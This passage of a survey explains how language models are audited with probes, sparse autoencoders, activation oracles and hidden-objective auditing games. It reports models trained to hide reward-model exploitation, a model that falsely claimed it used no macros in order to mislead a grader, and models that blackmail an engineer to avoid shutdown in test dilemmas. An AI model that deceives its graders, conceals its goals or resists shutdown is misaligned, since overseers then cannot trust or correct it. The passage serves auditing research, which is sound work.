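| OLMo-3-7B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In OLMo-3, swapping more of the moral directions changed moral judgment more, but the effect on refusal leveled off at about what swapping the harm direction alone achieved. Llama's refusals depended on much broader moral content. The Qwen result was inconclusive. Two models trained to follow the same rule can therefore refuse under different conditions. A model that relies on a narrow harm signal might accept a request that is clearly wrong but has few signs of harm.

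These results are suggestive. The OLMo-3 test used only 42 pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference between refusal and judgment (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal to explain.

Inserting text into the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B made the model refuse all seven harmless requests in a set and comply with six of ten requests it had refused. In a reasoning model like this, the activations at the end of the request don't determine whether it refuses, so the auditor also has to examine the reasoning that follows.

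### What fine-tuning changes

Companies often fine-tune a chat model, or train it further on their own examples. This can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests even if none of the examples is harmful. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a model can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or still can but refuses less.

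One study trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights, at the end of the request and at the end of the template. It then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data, such as general instructions, programming tasks and math problems, and applied the original probes to the 138 resulting models without retraining them. Reusing the probes tests whether the information is still in the same place, since a new probe could find it even if its form had changed.

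In 84 of the 138 models, fine-tuning added at least ten percentage points to the share of harmful requests answered. The table shows how much of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests remained, with 1 meaning no change. The last row is for a control probe that detects long requests.

| Median separation remaining | Refusal weakened (84 models) | Refusal kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
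| Harmfulness, end of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, end of template | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Request length, end of template | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the representations of harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained there (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the requests it complied with had moved furthest. The control shows that fine-tuning disturbs representations at this position in general, but the harmfulness signal tracked the change in refusal much more closely than the control did.

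In one example, a request for help robbing a bank scored 1.02 at the end of the template in the original Llama-3.1-8B. On this scale, the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful request scores 1. After fine-tuning on general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After the same amount of training on math problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

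This is unusually direct evidence about how further training affects a rule. In these models, the harmfulness of a request could still be read from the activations, but its connection to refusal appears to have weakened. Refusal rates alone would not have shown this. A developer who assumed that the model no longer recognized harmful requests might try to repair it by teaching it something its activations already contain. *HARC* (2026) describes a method that targets the connection by training the harmfulness and refusal directions to become active together on harmful requests.

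But as Cao and colleagues acknowledge, the study doesn't show that the model uses the signal the probe finds. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different collections, so some of the separation could reflect topic or style. The pattern held on requests matched for length and on requests from new sources, although the probe was weaker on the new sources even before fine-tuning.

Probes can also mislead an auditor who keeps the threshold set on the original model. In the models with weakened refusal, that threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when the probe was applied at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. Most of those requests still scored above harmless ones, so a new threshold would separate them again. Anyone who uses a probe as a monitor has to recalibrate it after each round of training.

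A signal for refusal at the start of an answer doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested a Qwen coding model after harmful fine-tuning. For 68 requests, the model gave a probability of 0.6 to 0.9 to opening with a refusal, but 52 of the answers went on to include harmful content. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), interventions made nearly all answers to factual questions open with refusal words, but only about a third were refusals when taken as a whole. An auditor has to read whole answers, because counting opening phrases can greatly overstate how often a model refuses.

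### Signs that a model will follow an instruction

Many rules reach a language model as ordinary instructions, such as "do not use this word". In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activations predict if it will follow such an instruction. They combined the same 100 writing tasks with five types of instruction, including using certain keywords, avoiding them, and ending with a given sentence. A simple program could check each answer, so the results didn't depend on another model's judgment.

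The probes were trained on activations from just before the answer began, in four models that are now old. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | New tasks, familiar instruction types | New instruction types |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 |
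| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 mini | 0.88 | 0.55 |

A probe trained on résumés could give some warning about a fitness plan with the same type of instruction. The probe was almost useless for a new type of instruction, and training on 25 types instead of five didn't help. For instructions that banned certain words, a probe trained on the other types scored between 0.44 and 0.52 in the early layers, depending on the model.

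Even the scores on new tasks may overstate what the probes found. If the researchers scored all the instruction types together, a probe could do fairly well by recognizing the type and predicting success for the easier ones. Phi-3, for example, followed one of the five types every time. Relying on the type would also explain why the signal disappeared on new types, although Heo and colleagues suggest instead that each type may have its own representation.

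Pushing activations along the direction that predicted success raised the share of instructions followed from 57% to 59% in Llama 2 7B and from 58% to 64% in Mistral, while random directions lowered it slightly. The direction therefore has some influence, but the gains were small. Further tests linked it more closely to the wording of the prompt than to the difficulty of the task, so an auditor should test several phrasings of the same instruction.

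More recent probes score higher but have a similar problem. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model will follow, with a best score of 0.97. Surface features of the prompts account for all but 17 percentage points of that score, so comparing a probe only with guessing would exaggerate how much the activations reveal.

### Sparse autoencoders

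The methods described so far require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes it as a second network trained to compress and reconstruct a model's activations, with most of its units inactive on any given input. Each unit, called a feature, adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Researchers hope the features will separate concepts that share units in the original model. They usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

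Joad and colleagues had some success with this approach. For each type of refusal, they selected the ten features that best distinguished refused from accepted requests. These features closely reproduced the refusal directions, with typical similarities of 0.85 to 0.97. Some features were common to many types of refusal, while others were specific to a topic or style. The shared features help explain why such different directions had nearly the same effect. Randomly chosen features had much weaker effects, so the selected features captured something specific to refusal.

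The features were no better than the original directions at locating the boundary, and sometimes worse. With features taken from requests for help with crimes, Llama refused 59% of the prompts it should have refused and 98% of those it should have answered, so its accuracy fell from 50% to 30.5%. The features' labels were also unreliable, as in the driving networks. The same feature could get a label about harm on one dataset and a label about the model's abilities on another.

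In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether features can show which parts of a probe matter. They used a truthfulness probe on Gemma 2 9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked about 16,000 features by how closely each matched the probe, and again by how strongly each influenced the answer. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

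Removing 16 features that were near the top of both rankings changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that only matched the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading more than removing the shared ones did, just as changing (3, 0) to (3, 4) in the earlier example moved the score without affecting the answer. But the gap in changed answers was smaller on data that wasn't used for the rankings, with 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

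Removing the shared features didn't make the model more truthful either. In a test of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only four changed the other way. The features seem to push the model toward saying "true", whether or not the statement is true. An auditor who saw only that removing the features changed many answers could easily mistake these features for the model's representation of truth.

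Tiwari and colleagues summarize earlier comparisons in which sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat ordinary probes and gave weaker control over behavior than features learned from labeled examples. Sparse autoencoders also reconstruct activations incompletely. The one in this experiment had a normalized error of 0.21, so its features didn't capture all of the activation. If a search through the features finds no trace of a rule, the rule may be in the part they didn't capture.

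## Language models audited for an objective their trainers hid

In the cases so far, the auditor knew the given rule and checked whether the network still followed it. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and others have to work out what that objective is. The first group knows the answer, so it can score the auditors' methods, just as researchers can score circuit-finding methods on transformers whose circuits are known.

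### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known auditing game in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The hidden objective concerned reward models, which developers train to predict how highly people would rate an answer and then use to score a chat model's answers during training. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can raise its score by exploiting those mistakes instead of giving better answers.

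The researchers trained a model to do this on purpose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who later audited a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe two stages:

1. The model was given training documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor.
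2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues used the other five biases to check what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, nothing would have led it to act on these five. They found that the model also showed behaviors that training had never rewarded, which is good evidence that it had learned something like "do whatever reward models prefer".

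Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. To succeed, a team had to identify the objective behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. They used sparse autoencoders (introduced in the previous section), prompts designed to provoke unusual behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team failed; it could only exchange messages with the model.

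The game doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, since the successful teams had both. Later work suggests the data mattered more. Bricken and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with a language model that investigates on its own. This auditor could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data.

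### AuditBench

Human auditing teams are scarce, and nobody can repeat an audit after learning the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used automated auditors in *AuditBench* to test 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety.

The researchers started from Llama 3.3 70B and trained each behavior into four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. In each pair, they used a weaker method to train one model not to confess and a stronger method for the other.

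The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behavior. In every investigation, it could chat with the model and write the model's general instructions. The table shows how often it succeeded overall with some of the additional tools.

| Additional tool | Success |
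|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests run by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, outside the chat format. User sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer. The helper, another language model, writes many varied prompts for the technique and returns all the results. Honesty steering changes the model's activations along a direction computed from honest and dishonest answers.

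User sampling, in which the auditor has a model write user messages, was especially useful for a behavior that appeared only with certain users. Some of the models gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. An auditor that didn't already know this rule had little reason to write tests in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic. But these models wrote messages from users who claimed to work there, so the auditor could test how the models treated such users. When the models had received the weaker training against confession, the auditor found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts.

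The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools made the auditor less successful.

These success rates are generous because a person who received the auditor's report would still have to choose among ten guesses. All 56 models also had a planted behavior, so the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

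### Good evidence that the auditor didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence on its own and still not help the auditor. They call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations for it.

The auditor often underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used it. When it prefilled the start of the model's reply, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.

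Tools could also distract the auditor. With the Petri summaries, it identified the habit of agreeing with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But it identified excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads.

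The third explanation is that the auditor still has to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to programming competitions, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Such features did help in another case, where the auditor found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in only 1 without it.

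Tools that used the model's activations did worse overall than the best prompting tools. But in a separate auditing game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), auditors who could only send prompts failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Translating activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to play a game in which it must get users to guess the word "tree" but never write it. The oracle revealed both the word and the purpose of the game.

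Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Researchers can, for example, instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations, and train the oracle to answer questions about the topic. They also train oracles to predict the text before or after the recorded activations. Nobody has a list of correct answers about hidden objectives, so an auditor has to hope that this training carries over to questions about them.

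Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a natural language autoencoder, which does not need known answers. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

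The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared distance of the real activations from their mean).

The score is 0 for a reconstructor that always returns the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions left out some of the information.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. The researchers first trained both parts on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the descriptions would start as ordinary English. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text that the reconstructor could still use. The researchers therefore checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by rephrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information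 seems to lie in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behavior. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the model's general instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description probably captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behavior was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

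### How the translations can be wrong

Natural language autoencoders often produce false statements about the text the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. The rate of these errors stayed about the same throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true.

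An auditor can check these statements against the text, but can't check "the model suspects a test" that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their rules of thumb only on statements about the text, so it's uncertain whether repetition is also a good sign for statements about the model's reasoning.

A question put to an oracle can also suggest its own answer. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings changed an oracle's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. If a conversation is about bombs, an oracle could judge the request harmful from the text, as most readers would, and report that the model considers it harmful. The answer might be correct, but it would be poor evidence of how the model itself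 represents the request.

The autoencoder results on the hidden-objective model show how hard it can be to tell where a description comes from. An automated auditor with an autoencoder could identify the objective without access to the training data. Some of the descriptions named the invented Oxford paper, although the paper did not appear in the text used to train the autoencoder. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the paper. A mention of Oxford is therefore strong evidence that the audited model had learned about the paper, but weaker evidence that it was using this information when it added chocolate to a recipe.

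The researchers also had help from earlier research, which had found a feature for reward-model bias in the layer they used, just before the middle of the model. An autoencoder trained on a later layer had features for individual biases but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would probably have to try several layers, which takes a lot of compute because each needs its own autoencoder.

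Simply searching the data sometimes worked better. When the auditor could search only the documents from the first stage, it often looked for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost immediately. It was less successful when it could also search the data from the later training, because it spent most of its time there.

### What developers use them for

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model switched to it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. Researchers therefore suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples.

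In an audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a task prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model represented this line as a way to mislead the grader. An auditor could establish the violation from the code alone. The descriptions added evidence that the false statement was deliberate, though claims of this kind are the hardest to verify.

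The descriptions can also indicate whether a model represents a situation as a test. If it does, its good behavior there may not carry over to ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined 50 points in each of Opus 4.6's answers on 16 evaluations. On ten of them, more than 5% of the answers had at least one description that mentioned being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally reduced the signs of awareness. But on a test involving blackmail, awareness showed up less often in the autoencoder's descriptions than in the model's own words, so the absence of such descriptions doesn't show that a model took a test for real use.

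*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why this kind of work has become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so auditors may learn less from reading it. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know why. Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

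### Training a model on written principles

Anthropic also gives Claude its principles in a document it calls a constitution. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training models to follow it. They tested the models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one, the AI learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair.

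The table gives the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option, averaged over the three kinds of dilemma.

| Additional training | Tokens | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
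| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce bad behavior on separate automated audits. The advice data was much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on this data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's broader audit.

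The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

A good score on a known test is weak evidence about how a model behaves in other situations if the developer trained it on cases similar to the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never chose blackmail on the test, yet it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. An auditor should ask what the developer trained on and keep some tests that played no part in training.

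Another experiment trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written with blackmail in mind. The improvement is large, but a model that still chooses blackmail in almost one case in five is far from following its principles reliably. Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

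Asking a model to state its rules is also a poor substitute for testing its behavior. In these experiments, models that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better, so they had not merely memorized it. But later reinforcement learning improved their recall without improving their answers to open questions about values. Models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference remained even in Opus 4.5.

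### Planted and natural behaviors

The main objection to auditing games is that a planted behavior may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic leaves clear traces in a model's activations, from which an auditor can often infer the topic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use such changes by comparing each unit of a trained model with the same unit in the earlier version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, and it suits anyone who wants to know what further training has changed. But ordinary training covers thousands of topics, so an unwanted behavior may not leave such a clear trace. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this difference could make their models unrealistically easy to audit.

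Planted behaviors may also be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained the models to hide them. A behavior that arises by accident may be in plain view, as the answers in Russian were. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026) reports that Anthropic's audits could detect an openly hostile model, but this is little evidence that they could detect one that conceals its aims.

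Sheshadri and colleagues respond to the objection by training their models in different ways. Since nobody knows which kind of training produces problems most like those of future models, they recommend trusting a tool only if it works on models trained in many ways. None of the tools they tested met that standard, because all of them gave little or no help on the models that were hardest to audit.

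The natural cases from Anthropic's own audits are a partial answer. The faulty translations were a real accident, and the training data confirmed the explanation. But the researchers already knew that the model was answering in the wrong language and only had to find out why. Finding a behavior that nobody has noticed is harder. Success is also difficult to measure outside an auditing game, because nobody knows how many such behaviors the auditors missed.
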